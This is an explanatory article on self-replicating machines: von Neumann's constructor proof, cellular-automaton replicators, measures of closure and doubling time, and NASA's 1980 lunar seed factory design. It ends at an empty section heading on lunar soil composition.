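# Self-replicating machines: theory, designs, working examples and what they imply for AI-run industry

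## What counts as a machine that copies itself

A self-replicating machine is one that builds a working copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to treat the idea seriously, in the mid-twentieth century. Engineers have since proposed such machines for mining the Moon, exploring other star systems and assembling products molecule by molecule. They are attractive because, if every copy can make further copies, their number grows exponentially, and one modest machine could in principle become an industry. Recent claims that AI-run industry could double in size about once a year rest on similar reasoning.

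Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials without help. Several machines copy themselves from inputs that are easier to work with, and arguments about whether they "really" self-replicate are mostly about what they were given to start with.

### What the machine starts with

Machines that copy themselves differ in how much of the manufacturing they do. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, described simple robots made of cubes that build more robots from a supply of cubes. Each cube is a finished module, so the people who made the cubes have already done most of the work, and the robot only has to put them together. Freitas and Zachary (1981) designed, on paper, a factory for the Moon that would start from soil. Mining robots would dig up the soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, a fabrication section would cast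 and cut parts, and an assembly section would build the parts into a copy of the factory.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes both extremes of this contrast. At one extreme, a working industrial robot stands in a row of others that are complete except for one fuse. It takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, making a second working robot. At the other, a machine copies itself out of a plasma containing every isotope in equal amounts. The report counts both as self-replication, differing only in how much order the machine has to bring to its surroundings. Human beings fall somewhere in between. By the study's estimate, it would take about 10^28 bits to describe 100 kg of randomly mixed atoms, while the human chromosomes hold about 10^10 bits. The comparison is loose, since a body is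 nothing like a random mixture, but it illustrates that people too rely on a very well-stocked environment.

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, turns the difference of degree into a ratio, the "degree of self replication":

degree = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of the parts it receives

Where the parts vary a lot, Chirikjian uses the most complicated one. For a robot made of 200 simple pieces, the degree is 4 if it builds its copy from four modules of 50 pieces each, and 200 if it has to assemble loose pieces. He puts existing machines at tens or hundreds and a bacterium, which builds with amino acids, lipids and nucleotides, at perhaps millions. These figures are rough because complexity can be measured by the number of pieces, the energy needed to make them or the length of the program that makes them, and the results differ.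 But a single microprocessor among the inputs lowers the degree on any of these measures. A robot also has an easier job when the parts are laid out in a neat grid than when they are jumbled in a bowl.

Feedstock is whatever the machine receives, which may be raw ore, refined material, finished parts or complete modules. Freitas and Gilbreath's study proposed working through the feedstocks in order of difficulty. A robot arm would first assemble a duplicate of itself from finished parts and subassemblies, and then, given extra parts, make some useful products too. Next it would get only metal ingots, bars and sheets. This is a much bigger step, because the robot now needs machines to shape the metal and has to copy those machines as well. In the last phase it would get only ores and soil, so it would also need a chemical plant and have to copy that too. Chirikjian considers this the basic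 difficulty of the field, because a more complex system can use simpler inputs but there is more of it to reproduce.

Designers usually avoid the problem by having the machine make only its frame and other simple parts. They supply the rest as vitamin parts, meaning components that the machine needs but cannot make, such as chips, motors or lasers. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain the term by analogy with humans, who reproduce but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves. Chirikjian argues for simply counting such components as inputs. He points out that bacteria also depend on complex nutrients, and that a machine that depends on outside supplies is safer because people can cut them off. That seems fair as engineering, but it means that almost anything will pass as a self-replicating machine if its designer may reclassify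 enough of it as inputs. The robot with the fuse is the extreme case. A claim of self-replication is therefore hard to judge without the list of vitamin parts.

### Closure, and why the percentages mislead

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicating system supplies for itself. There are several needs, and a system can meet one and fail another:

- materials: can it obtain every substance it consists of?
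- parts: can it make every component?
- energy: can it generate enough power, in the right form?
- information: can it control the whole process?
- assembly: can it put the parts together?

The RepRap, a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts, leaves all the assembly to people. A lunar factory that dug up and refined all of its own metal while operators on Earth steered it would have closure of materials but not of information. A factory with full closure can still take in a steady flow of sunlight and soil. Freitas and Zachary note that a system completely cut off from its environment could not replicate without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

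Being able to make every part is not quite enough either. The factory has to make enough of each, and make them fast enough. And whenever a designer fills a gap by adding a machine, the new machine has parts of its own, which may need yet more machines. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for this process to come to an end. Say that each part in the design requires, on average, *r* new parts in the equipment that makes it. A design that begins with *P* parts then grows to

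P + rP + r²P + …

which adds up to P/(1 − r) if *r* is less than 1, and has no limit if *r* is 1 or more. At r = 0.5 the final design has twice as many parts as the first draft, and at r = 0.9 it has ten times as many. So closure may be possible in principle and still demand a far larger factory than anyone set out to build.

The literature usually gives closure as a single percentage, but that percentage depends heavily on what is measured. For example, a hypothetical machine that weighs 100 kg and has 200 parts might cast its 20 heavy frame pieces, which together weigh 95 kg, and need the other 180 parts from outside. Its closure would be 95% by mass and 10% by part count. *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, gives a real printer's self-made share as 48% by part count without nuts, bolts and washers, and 13% with them. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) estimates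 that the proposed spacecraft could replicate 70% of its own mass, with the microchips and other microelectronics brought along from the start.

Mass is a sensible measure for a space mission, where the cost lies in the launch. If a factory on the Moon can supply 96% of its own mass, only 4% has to come from Earth, which cuts the mass to be launched 25-fold. NASA's study calls that remaining fraction the Tukey ratio. Mass is a poor measure, however, of how close a machine is to independence. Freitas and Merkle quote the observation that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, a ratio they put at roughly 35,000 to 1. Making the missing few per cent may therefore take more industry than everything the machine makes for itself. The figures of 90 to 96% that designers of space factories often repeat also need care, because Freitas and Zachary trace them to studies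 of particular manufacturing jobs in space, none of which involved a factory replicating itself.

### Copies, near-copies and growth

No machine can make exact copies forever, because small errors always occur. Jones and colleagues therefore define self-replication in engineering terms, as making a copy that falls within set tolerances and works as well as the original. They use self-reproduction for making an approximate copy, whose errors may or may not matter. Living things reproduce in this sense, and replication is the stricter special case. The distinction matters most over many generations. If each copy of a printer were slightly less accurate than the machine that made it, the printer might pass any test of a single copy, but its descendants might soon stop working. Other authors use the two words more or less interchangeably, so the word in a paper's title doesn't reliably indicate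 which kind of copying its machine did.

Jones and colleagues also distinguish "autotrophic" replication, in which a machine copies itself from raw materials without help, from "assisted" replication, in which people or other machines do some of the work. They knew of no artificial machine that could replicate autotrophically.

A machine can also build things, even large parts of itself, without replicating. The NASA study distinguishes five kinds of behaviour. Production means making useful goods while the machine itself stays the same. Replication means making a complete second machine. Growth means the machine adds to its own mass but keeps its original design, and evolution means it becomes more complex or takes on new functions. Repair means the machine works on itself without changing the number, designed mass or complexity of machines. A factory that replaces its own worn bearings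 is still only one factory, though it may need many of the abilities required for replication.

If the goal is output, growth can serve as well as replication, because a factory that doubles in size can do the work of two. The lunar plant that Freitas and Zachary designed would mostly grow outwards from a 100-ton seed, and would send out separate copies only when there was a reason to. Evolution can also take the place of replication. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) proposes starting with simple equipment that cannot replicate and improving it in stages. Such an industry might reach full closure without ever copying itself, because each generation would build something more advanced than itself.

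A group of machines can replicate even if no single machine in it can copy itself. A lathe, which cuts spinning material, cannot make all of its own parts, but a machine shop with enough different tools can make all of those tools, as von Neumann observed. On the largest scale, Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States, which as a group can produce more factories, since they produced the existing ones. Critics reply that this group includes people and would soon come to a halt without them. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system which makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever or whatever controls it. That answer defines the term, but it doesn't tell us whether machines could do the job alone, because human workers supplied the control and much of the assembly in every one of those factories. The size of the smallest group of machines that could keep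 itself going is also an open question, as Freitas and Zachary noted in 1981.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time, T, is the time in which a population of machines becomes twice as large. If there are N0 machines at the start, then after a time t there are

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply the population by 1,024, and twenty by a little over a million. The first thousandfold increase takes ten years if the population doubles every year, and a century if it doubles every ten years. The formula also applies to a stock of productive capital. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in one year at 100%.

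Freitas and Gilbreath give a table for a 100-ton lunar unit that takes one working year to copy itself, after a first year of setup. After 11 working years there are 1,024 units, with a total output of 102,400 tons a year. The table allows two calendar years for each working year, so this happens in calendar year 22. A doubling time quoted in working years leaves out the time when the machines stand idle.

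Exponential growth also requires that the copies can make copies. If only the original machine can do so, making one copy per period, there are 11 machines after ten periods instead of 1,024. For this reason the NASA study included a "fertility test", in which the copy had to build a further copy in the same way. The machines must last, and the supply of feedstock, including vitamin parts, must double along with them. They also need space. Freitas and Zachary mention a geometrical argument that units packed side by side on a flat surface can double for only as many generations as each unit has sides, after which the inner units are walled in and growth becomes quadratic. They thought a factory could avoid this by keeping transport routes open to the units in the middle.

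### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about self-replicating machines comes from very different sources, and each can answer a different question.

- Mathematical proofs: is there any contradiction in a machine that builds its own copy? The central idea is von Neumann's universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine of a given class from a description of it.
- Paper designs for seed factories, small starting plants meant to grow mostly from local materials: what equipment would such a factory need, and how much closure would it reach if everything worked?
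- The dispute over molecular assemblers, proposed devices that would build by placing reactive molecules one at a time: do chemistry and physics permit replication on that scale?
- Laboratory robots: can real hardware complete a copy, and from which parts?
- RepRap: what happens when a machine that makes only some of its parts goes out into the world and people supply the rest?
- National economic data: how fast could a whole industrial economy expand if machines did all the work and all the output went into making more of them?

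## Mathematical proof that a machine can build its own copy

In the late 1940s von Neumann asked how a machine would have to be organised to build another like itself. He outlined an answer in a 1948 lecture and worked on a rigorous version in 1952 and 1953. At the time there were two good arguments that no such machine could exist.

### Two reasons to think it impossible

The first is that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann wrote in *General and Logical Theory of Automata* that if one machine can build another, it must in some way contain a complete description of the other, as well as equipment to interpret that description and carry it out. So the builder should always be more complicated than what it builds, and complexity should fall with each generation. Machine tools fit this pattern, since they are more complicated than the parts they cut.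 But living things reproduce without any loss of complexity, and over long periods evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones.

The second argument concerns self-description. To build its own copy, a machine needs a plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which von Neumann's colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death in 1957, gives a concrete version of this problem. Suppose a machine fills a rectangle of *a* by *b* squares on a grid, and its plan lists the contents of every square. With punctuation and a few numbers for position, the plan takes up at least 2*ab* + 12 squares. A machine of 10,000 squares would need a plan of at least 20,012 squares, which cannot fit inside it.

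### One description, used twice

Von Neumann's solution has three working parts and a description. Let φ(X) be a machine-readable description of a machine X.

- **A**, the constructor, takes φ(X) and builds X from parts in its surroundings.
- **B**, the copier, takes any description and makes a duplicate of it, without acting on what it contains.
- **C**, the controller, switches A and B on in turn, attaches the duplicate description to the new machine and sets it loose.

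A is the universal constructor. Von Neumann adapted the idea from Alan Turing, who had shown that a single computing machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. Turing's machine only writes symbols on a tape, whereas A builds machines.

None of the three parts can reproduce itself. Together, they turn φ(X) into a new X with its own copy of φ(X), whatever X happens to be. The last step is to let X be A + B + C:

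1. At the start there is one system, (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on A, which follows the description as instructions and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine doesn't have a description yet.
3. C switches on B, which copies the description mark by mark.
4. C attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it. There are now two systems of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The regress stops at step 3. The description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't need to cover itself, because the new machine gets its description from the copier, which can duplicate a text that doesn't describe itself. Von Neumann also pointed out that the reasoning isn't circular, because A + B + C is complete before anyone writes its description, and adding the description doesn't change A, B or C.

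The order of the middle steps can vary. In von Neumann's 1949 lectures in Illinois, copying comes first, and the constructor uses up one description as it works. If the copier makes only two copies, the parent is left without one and can't reproduce again. Burks adds in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that a third copy solves this.

Copying also answers the first objection. The copier has a fixed size, but it can duplicate a description of any length, so nothing has to shrink from one generation to the next. The offspring can even be more complicated than the parent. If D is any other machine, then A + B + C with the description φ(A + B + C + D) will build A + B + C + D and pass on the longer description. From then on, every generation makes a D as well as a copy of itself. Designers of self-replicating factories find the scheme attractive because D could be any useful product.

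Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make machines at least as complicated as themselves, while those below it can make only simpler ones. He guessed, without calculating it, that the threshold would be in the millions of parts if the parts were simple, and he said that the number would depend on what counts as a part.

### The comparison with DNA

Von Neumann gave his 1948 lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, which cells turned out to use in the same two ways his machine uses its description. A cell reads its DNA as instructions when it makes proteins, and copies the DNA before dividing, regardless of what the instructions are. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes, which assemble proteins, the copier to the enzyme DNA polymerase, the controller to the molecules that switch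 genes on and off, and the description to the DNA itself. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, described the genetic code script as containing only "a description of the executive function, not the function itself". φ does nothing without A, just as DNA does nothing without the machinery that reads it.

The scheme also has something like mutation. If a random change occurs in the part of the description that covers D, the offspring make a different by-product and pass the change on. A change in the part that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

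Von Neumann said the comparison with living organisms has limits. He thought a gene probably contains only general cues, whereas his machine needs a complete description of everything it builds. An engineer who follows his scheme therefore has to write down far more than an organism inherits.

### From a sea of parts to a grid

Von Neumann first imagined his machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks later called this the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and contact but not with force or energy. Burks reconstructed a list of eight parts from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in June 1948. Four of the parts process signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. The machine would wait for parts to drift into it and test each one to identify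 it, for example by checking whether it passes on a pulse, which would distinguish a signal-carrying part from a girder. The description would be a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder at a joint means 1 and a bare joint means 0.

Von Neumann saw that the result depends on the choice of parts. If each part can already do most of what an organism does, there is nothing left to explain. If the parts are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry. He chose parts in between, and admitted that by taking them for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. The kinematic machine starts with finished components, and the proof leaves open where they come from, which is again the question of feedstock.

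Von Neumann soon gave up on the floating parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that exact rules for how parts move, touch and sense one another are hard to write and not worth the effort. The model's movements are too unlike real mechanics to teach anyone engineering, and they are irrelevant to the logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid instead. Von Neumann first planned a three-dimensional one. According to Freitas and Merkle, he bought the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find to work it out, until two colleagues showed him that two dimensions were enough.

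The result was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update in step by the same local rule. In von Neumann's version each square cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states in some region of the grid. Nothing moves, and building something means changing the states of blank cells. The 29 states fall into five groups:

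| Group | States | What the cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Stay as they are until a signal arrives; serve as empty space and raw material |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carry pulses up, down, left or right, like wires |
| Special transmission | 8 | Carry pulses too, but can erase ordinary and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Combine, delay and branch signals |
| Sensitised | 8 | Serve as short-lived stages while a blank cell turns into something else |

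The machine makes a working cell by sending a short train of pulses into a blank one. The pulses and gaps move the cell through the sensitised states until it settles into a working state. For instance, the train 1111 produces a confluent cell, and 10000 produces an ordinary transmission cell that points right. A single pulse from a special transmission cell erases an ordinary transmission cell or a confluent cell.

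The machine builds with a constructing arm made of two parallel lines of cells, one ordinary and one special. Pulses along the two lines lengthen or shorten the arm. The machine extends the arm to the far corner of the building site, then withdraws it row by row, and the retreating tip leaves cells behind in the states specified in the description. A last pulse, into the bottom left corner, starts the new machine. Until then, all of the new machine's cells must be inactive, because if the half-built machine were already running, it could send out pulses and ruin its own construction.

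The description is stored on a tape, a row of cells in which a blank cell means 0 and a transmission cell pointing down means 1. The tape cannot move, so the machine extends a loop of cells to the tape cell it needs to read and sends the sequence 10101 around the loop. If the tape cell is a 1, the whole sequence comes back. If it is blank, the first four bits turn it into a transmission cell and only the last bit comes back. Reading a 0 therefore erases it, so the machine has to write it back before going on.

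With these pieces, von Neumann and Burks showed that the grid can hold a universal constructor, which can build any pattern that is inactive at the start. The constructor can itself start out inactive, so it can build its own copy. It is "universal" only for this class of patterns. Some patterns no constructor can build, because no earlier pattern leads to them, and they exist only if someone puts them on the grid at the start. A universal constructor also doesn't automatically belong to the class of things it can build, as Barry McMullin points out in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. Von Neumann ensured that his did by restricting the class to inactive patterns.

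### Running the machine

Von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in 1953 without finishing the design, and Burks worked out how to complete it. Nobody could run it at the time. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, cites a 1955 estimate that the machine and its tape would take up about 200,000 cells, so simulating one reproduction would need at least twice as many. Freitas and Merkle speak of many millions of cells, but the proof holds whichever figure is right.

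Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili programmed the first working version in 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, by Pesavento, describes a grid with 32 possible states per cell instead of 29. The three additional states let two signals cross at a confluent cell. Signals can't cross directly in von Neumann's grid, so his design needed a bulky device that turned each signal into a code, sent all the codes down a shared line and decoded them at the other end. The new rule also lets a confluent cell store one bit. These changes make the constructor substantially smaller than the one in Burks's edition.

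Pesavento's machine reads its tape several times to find where to put the new tape, measure the length of its own tape, copy that tape, and then follow it as building instructions. In a demonstration published with Pesavento's article, one complete construction takes 449,127 steps. The machine runs on a version of von Neumann's rule with extra states, so the demonstration doesn't test his exact rule. But the extra states mainly simplify the wiring, and Pesavento could match the machine's main operations to von Neumann's, so the demonstration is good evidence that the design works.

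### Much smaller machines, and what counts as copying

A universal constructor can build an enormous range of machines, but to reproduce, it only needs to build a copy of itself. *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) concludes that universal construction is sufficient for self-reproduction but not necessary. To show this, Langton designed a small loop on a grid of cells that can each be in one of eight states. The loop's description circulates inside it as a stream of signals.

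*Self-reproduction of the SR loop* (Sayama, 1998) describes how the loop reproduces. Copies of the circulating signals travel out along an arm and make its tip grow straight ahead and then turn left. After three left turns, the tip meets the base of the arm and closes a second loop that already contains the signals. The connection between the two loops then disappears. The loop has only 86 cells and copies itself in 151 steps. In *Simple Systems Exhibiting Self-Directed Replication*, Reggia, Armentrout and colleagues removed the sheath of cells around the signals and found still smaller designs, including one with five cells that copies itself in 15 steps.

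These loops make von Neumann's guess of millions of parts look far too high, but they also do much less than his machine. Langton's loop can build only more loops. The loops also raise the question of how simple a pattern can be and still count as self-reproducing. Burks gives an extreme example, a grid of two-state cells in which any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1. A single 1 soon fills the grid with copies of itself, but the grid's rule does all the copying.

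Von Neumann, Burks and Langton each proposed a test to exclude such cases. Von Neumann, who had growing crystals in mind, suggested that a self-reproducing system must also be able to pass on mutations. Burks required that it be able to perform any computation. Langton's looser standard was that the pattern must direct its own copying, so that the copying is not just a consequence of the rule. His loop meets this standard but not Burks's. Burks's test is clear but arbitrary, because a system can reproduce without being able to perform every computation. Langton's seems closer to what people mean by self-reproduction, but it is hard to apply, since everything that happens on a grid is ultimately a consequence of the rule.

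### Machines that inspect themselves

All the machines described so far start with a description of themselves. Von Neumann decided against the simpler approach of having a machine examine its own body and work from that. To find out the state of a cell, a machine has to send pulses into it. If the cell belongs to an active machine, the pulses may set off other activity and change what the machine is trying to copy. A tape holding a description avoids this problem because it stays inactive. Von Neumann also suspected that copying without a description would lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference.

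In the 1970s the computer scientist Richard Laing showed that a machine could copy itself by first inspecting its own parts. Laing's machines, which existed only on paper, were strings of simple parts that could slide along each other. One string could examine another that was passive and write a description of it. By taking turns, the parts of a machine could produce a complete description of the whole, from which the machine could then build a copy. Von Neumann's difficulty arises when a machine tries to examine all of itself while all of it is running, and a machine can avoid this by keeping the part under examination passive. The machine must also be able to identify its parts by inspection, which isn't possible in von Neumann's grid because a machine there cannot determine the state of an arbitrary cell.

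A machine that copies itself by inspecting its own body doesn't need an engineer to supply a blueprint, but it will also copy any damage unless it has something to compare itself with. A machine with a separate description can build an undamaged copy even when it is worn or dented, as long as it still works.

### Recent results: computing and constructing

Von Neumann's constructor can also serve as a general-purpose computer. But in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that some systems can support a computer but not a self-replicating machine, even though programmers can write programs that print their own text.

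A cellular automaton can be universal in two senses. It is *locally universal* if some bounded region of it, which may grow as the computation needs more memory, can compute anything a general-purpose computer can. It is *globally universal* if it can imitate the whole of any other cellular automaton of the same dimension, cell by cell. In both cases the translation between the automaton and what it imitates has to be simple, because otherwise the translation might be doing the computation instead of the automaton.

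The proof also needs a minimum standard for replication. A bounded pattern must change over at least two time steps and give rise to any number of copies, all of which go through the same changes. This standard is weak, and Langton's loop meets it. Cotler and colleagues then built a one-dimensional automaton that fails even this standard, although it contains moving "heads" that can each carry out any computation. The heads read and write on cells as they travel, and they mark every cell they leave. A head stops for good if it enters cells marked by another or comes too close to another head. Since no head can leave anything in its surroundings for others to use, none can make another.

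Cotler and colleagues show that the three abilities form a strict hierarchy. Every globally universal automaton can support self-replicating machines that also compute, and every automaton that supports such machines is locally universal, but neither statement holds in reverse. They also prove that one dimension is enough for a machine like von Neumann's. Nobody knows whether self-replication is possible in Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states that can perform any computation.

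The result shows that a machine that can compute can't necessarily construct. To construct, it must also be able to act on the material it is made of, and von Neumann had to design the constructing arm separately to provide that ability. The result concerns grids, so it doesn't show which physical machines are feasible.

The old dispute about trivial copying has also moved on. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, asks what distinguishes an object that reproduces itself from one that its environment copies, and proposes a test based on experiments. Change something in the object and see whether its offspring inherit the change. The parts whose changes are inherited are its code, and the parts whose changes are not inherited are its machine, because the offspring's machine is rebuilt from the code. The object counts as a self-reproducer if four things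 are true:

- it multiplies;
- it can be divided into code and machine in this way;
- its machine can be worked out from its code;
- the code stops being copied when someone removes the machine.

Doubrovinski proves that the spreading 1s in Burks's example fail the test, as does any pattern on a grid whose rule copies every pattern. The parts of von Neumann's machine should fail too. The constructor A can build another A if someone gives it the right description, but it doesn't copy the description, so the new A can't build another. The copier B duplicates descriptions but not itself. Doubrovinski shows that von Neumann's complete machine passes if certain explicit hypotheses hold, but this has not yet been proved without them.

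Doubrovinski also proves, in a simplified model, that watching an object reproduce is never enough to tell whether it was built from a description or simply copied, so one has to intervene. If a self-inspecting machine like Laing's passes on changes to its body, it would seem to have no separate code and so fail the test, even though it clearly carries out its own reproduction. The definition therefore captures von Neumann's way of reproducing better than it captures reproduction in general.

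### What the proof takes for granted

In terms of closure, von Neumann proved that a machine can supply its own information and do its own assembly. Both of his models take materials, parts and energy as given. The kinematic machine floats in an endless supply of finished components, much as laboratory robots in later decades worked with prepared modules. On the grid, any blank cell can become any component after a few pulses, so there is no mining or refining, and a microchip would be no harder to make than a girder.

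Von Neumann planned to ignore fuel and energy in his first design, and considered adding a battery to the list of parts later. The proof also provides no useful information about speed, because a step on the grid doesn't correspond to any length of time in a factory. His model of how fast an economy can expand is separate from this proof.

The model also leaves out wear and error. Its cells never break down, and they all update at exactly the same moment. The machine is fragile, since one wrong pulse can spoil a construction and a random change in A, B or C will usually end reproduction. Freitas and Merkle note that the constructor has to assume its building site is blank because it has no general way to check. It also can't inspect another machine to repair it.

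Von Neumann addressed the problem of errors in the discussion after his 1948 lecture. He considered a computer that makes one mistake in every 10^10 operations and has to solve a problem that takes 10^12. On average it will make 100 mistakes, which makes it useless. But if three such computers compare results after every operation and accept the majority's answer, the chance of failure on the whole problem falls to 10^12 × 3 × 10^-20, or about one in 33 million. He planned a version of the self-reproducing machine that would take random errors into account, but left no completed work on it.

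This redundancy protects a calculation, but it doesn't replace worn parts. When asked at the same meeting about machines that could repair themselves, von Neumann had no doubt that someone could design them. He thought the difficulty was in the materials, because injured tissue tends to restore itself and metal mostly doesn't.

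## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself if somebody supplies its parts. In the summer of 1980, a group working for NASA asked what such a machine would need if it had to start from lunar soil and sunlight. The group produced an engineering argument but built nothing, and it calculated some of its numbers and assumed others.

### How the study came about

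In June 1979 NASA's advisory council held a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where one group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. Both began with 100 tons of machinery and an investment of about $1 billion. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that copied itself would take less than 20. Robert Frosch, then the head of NASA, promoted the idea in a speech that September. He believed the technology already existed and that engineers could develop a replicating machine in about a decade.

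NASA then funded a ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California, jointly with the American Society for Engineering Education. From 23 June to 29 August 1980, 65 scientists, engineers, professors and NASA staff put in roughly 10,000 hours, at a cost of under $1 million. The organisers had informally decided to study only partly automated factories in space, because full self-replication was controversial. But Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody examine full self-replication. Four participants left their team to form a new one: Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Richard Laing, who had designed the self-inspecting machines of the 1970s.

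Three of the four team members had already published on self-replicating systems, so the team was enthusiastic about the idea rather than neutral. Freitas also edited the final report with William Gilbreath of NASA, and the history he later wrote with Merkle is partly a participant's account.

### A factory that copies itself and a factory that grows

The team worked on two designs. Von Tiesenhausen had developed the first at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. In it, one plant turns soil into metal bars, sheets and other stock, and a second plant turns the stock into parts. Some of the parts go to a production facility that makes goods for export. The rest go to a "universal constructor", a term the team took from von Neumann. Its stationary half sorts and loads the parts, while its mobile half drives to a new site and builds a complete second factory. The parent factory then copies its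 instructions into the new one and hands over control. In one plan, each factory builds three copies at the same time, then stops replicating and starts making goods. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

The second design, by Freitas, is the 100-ton seed that mostly grows outwards. It unfolds into a disc and expands its chemical plant, workshops and power supply at the same relative rate.

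Freitas and Gilbreath report that the team saw the two designs converging, since both need materials processing, parts fabrication and assembly. But the designs differ greatly in size: the first would run on a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres and producing tens of gigawatts, while the seed would run on 1.7 megawatts. The estimates that follow are for the seed.

### From soil to finished machine

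The landing craft would land in an area that NASA had already mapped from orbit at one-metre resolution. Robots would put up a small temporary solar array and three radio beacons, which they would use to navigate because the team considered computer vision too difficult. A robot receiving signals from all three beacons could work out its position to within a centimetre without having to recognise hills and craters. With two-metre-high antennas, the beacons would stand about 2.6 km apart.

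Next, five paving robots would focus sunlight on levelled ground, melt the soil at about 1,550 K and let it harden into slabs of basalt. They would finish a platform 120 metres across in one working year.

Material would then move through the factory in this order:

1. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul it to hoppers. They bring the waste back to fill the inner edge of the pit, so that the platform can later expand over ground they have already mined.
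2. The chemical sector separates the minerals with electric fields, then uses hydrofluoric acid and other processes to extract metals, other elements and the chemicals the factory itself uses.
3. The fabrication sector casts parts from basalt, aluminium, magnesium, iron and steel, and lasers cut those that must be very accurate. Electrical wire is aluminium with insulation of spun basalt.
4. In the assembly sector, robots store the parts, fit them together and inspect the results. Mobile robots carry finished assemblies to the edge of the factory and install them, or use them for repairs.

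A computer at the centre, partly underground for protection from radiation, runs all of this. A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the platform supplies the power. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tons of its own components per working year:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1.0 | no figure |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
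| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | 0.1–20 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.0 | 16 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 | 40 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 | supplies the power |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The team chose 100 tons as a trial value for the seed's mass, so the table doesn't show that a seed would weigh that much. Freitas and Zachary explain that the figure was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, that Frosch had used it in public, and that it lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for factories that only partly replicated and 433 tons for an interstellar probe. Some equipment was also close to its minimum size. For example, the smallest practical acid plant would weigh about one ton,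 and the seed has two of 1.25 tons each. The team chose the replication time of one year in a similar way. It then estimated the masses of the subsystems and found that 100 tons fell within the range for the total. This is a loose check for consistency, because the top of the range is more than twice the bottom.

Most of the uncertainty is in the chemical plant, whose estimated power needs vary almost thirtyfold. The canopy's output is limited because it covers only the platform, a disc 120 metres across with an area of about 11,300 square metres. It would receive some 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead and, at the 15% efficiency the team assumed for the other design, generate about 2.3 megawatts. That is enough for the nominal 1.7 megawatts but only a fifth of the upper estimate of 11.5. To meet the upper estimate, the canopy would have to be five times as large and, at the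 same weight per square metre, would weigh more than the entire 100-ton seed. The factory would also have to make another canopy of that size for every copy.

The computing requirement was the most cautious of the estimates. The seed's memory of 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, would now fit on an ordinary memory card, although that doesn't mean that anyone could write the software.

### How fast it would grow

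Freitas and Gilbreath also give a faster schedule than simple doubling every working year, in which all existing units work together on the next one. If one unit takes a year to build a copy, N units take 1/N of a year, and the number of units multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of 2. By the end of the tenth working year, there are 12,367 units producing over 1.2 million tons a year, compared with 512 units under simple doubling.

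According to the text, this would take "just 10 years", but these are working years, equal to 20 calendar years, presumably because of the two-week lunar night. A formula beside the table also wrongly makes output proportional to the logarithm of the number of units, whereas the table correctly gives 100 tons per unit.

The fast schedule requires the work to divide perfectly among the units. A thousand units would together have to finish a new 100-ton factory in about nine hours. Castings need time to cool and parts have to travel between sites, so the schedule is an upper limit on the speed of growth rather than a forecast.

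The financial estimate depends on the same growth. The team assumed that a factory would spend 20 years growing a thousandfold before it sold anything. If the original seed could produce goods equal to its own value each year and inflation ran at 10%, investors would recover their money after about two days of production. If it could produce only a hundredth of its value each year, they would need eight months. The team also assumed constant demand, though it warned that a flood of products would lower prices.

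### Whether the soil contains the right elements

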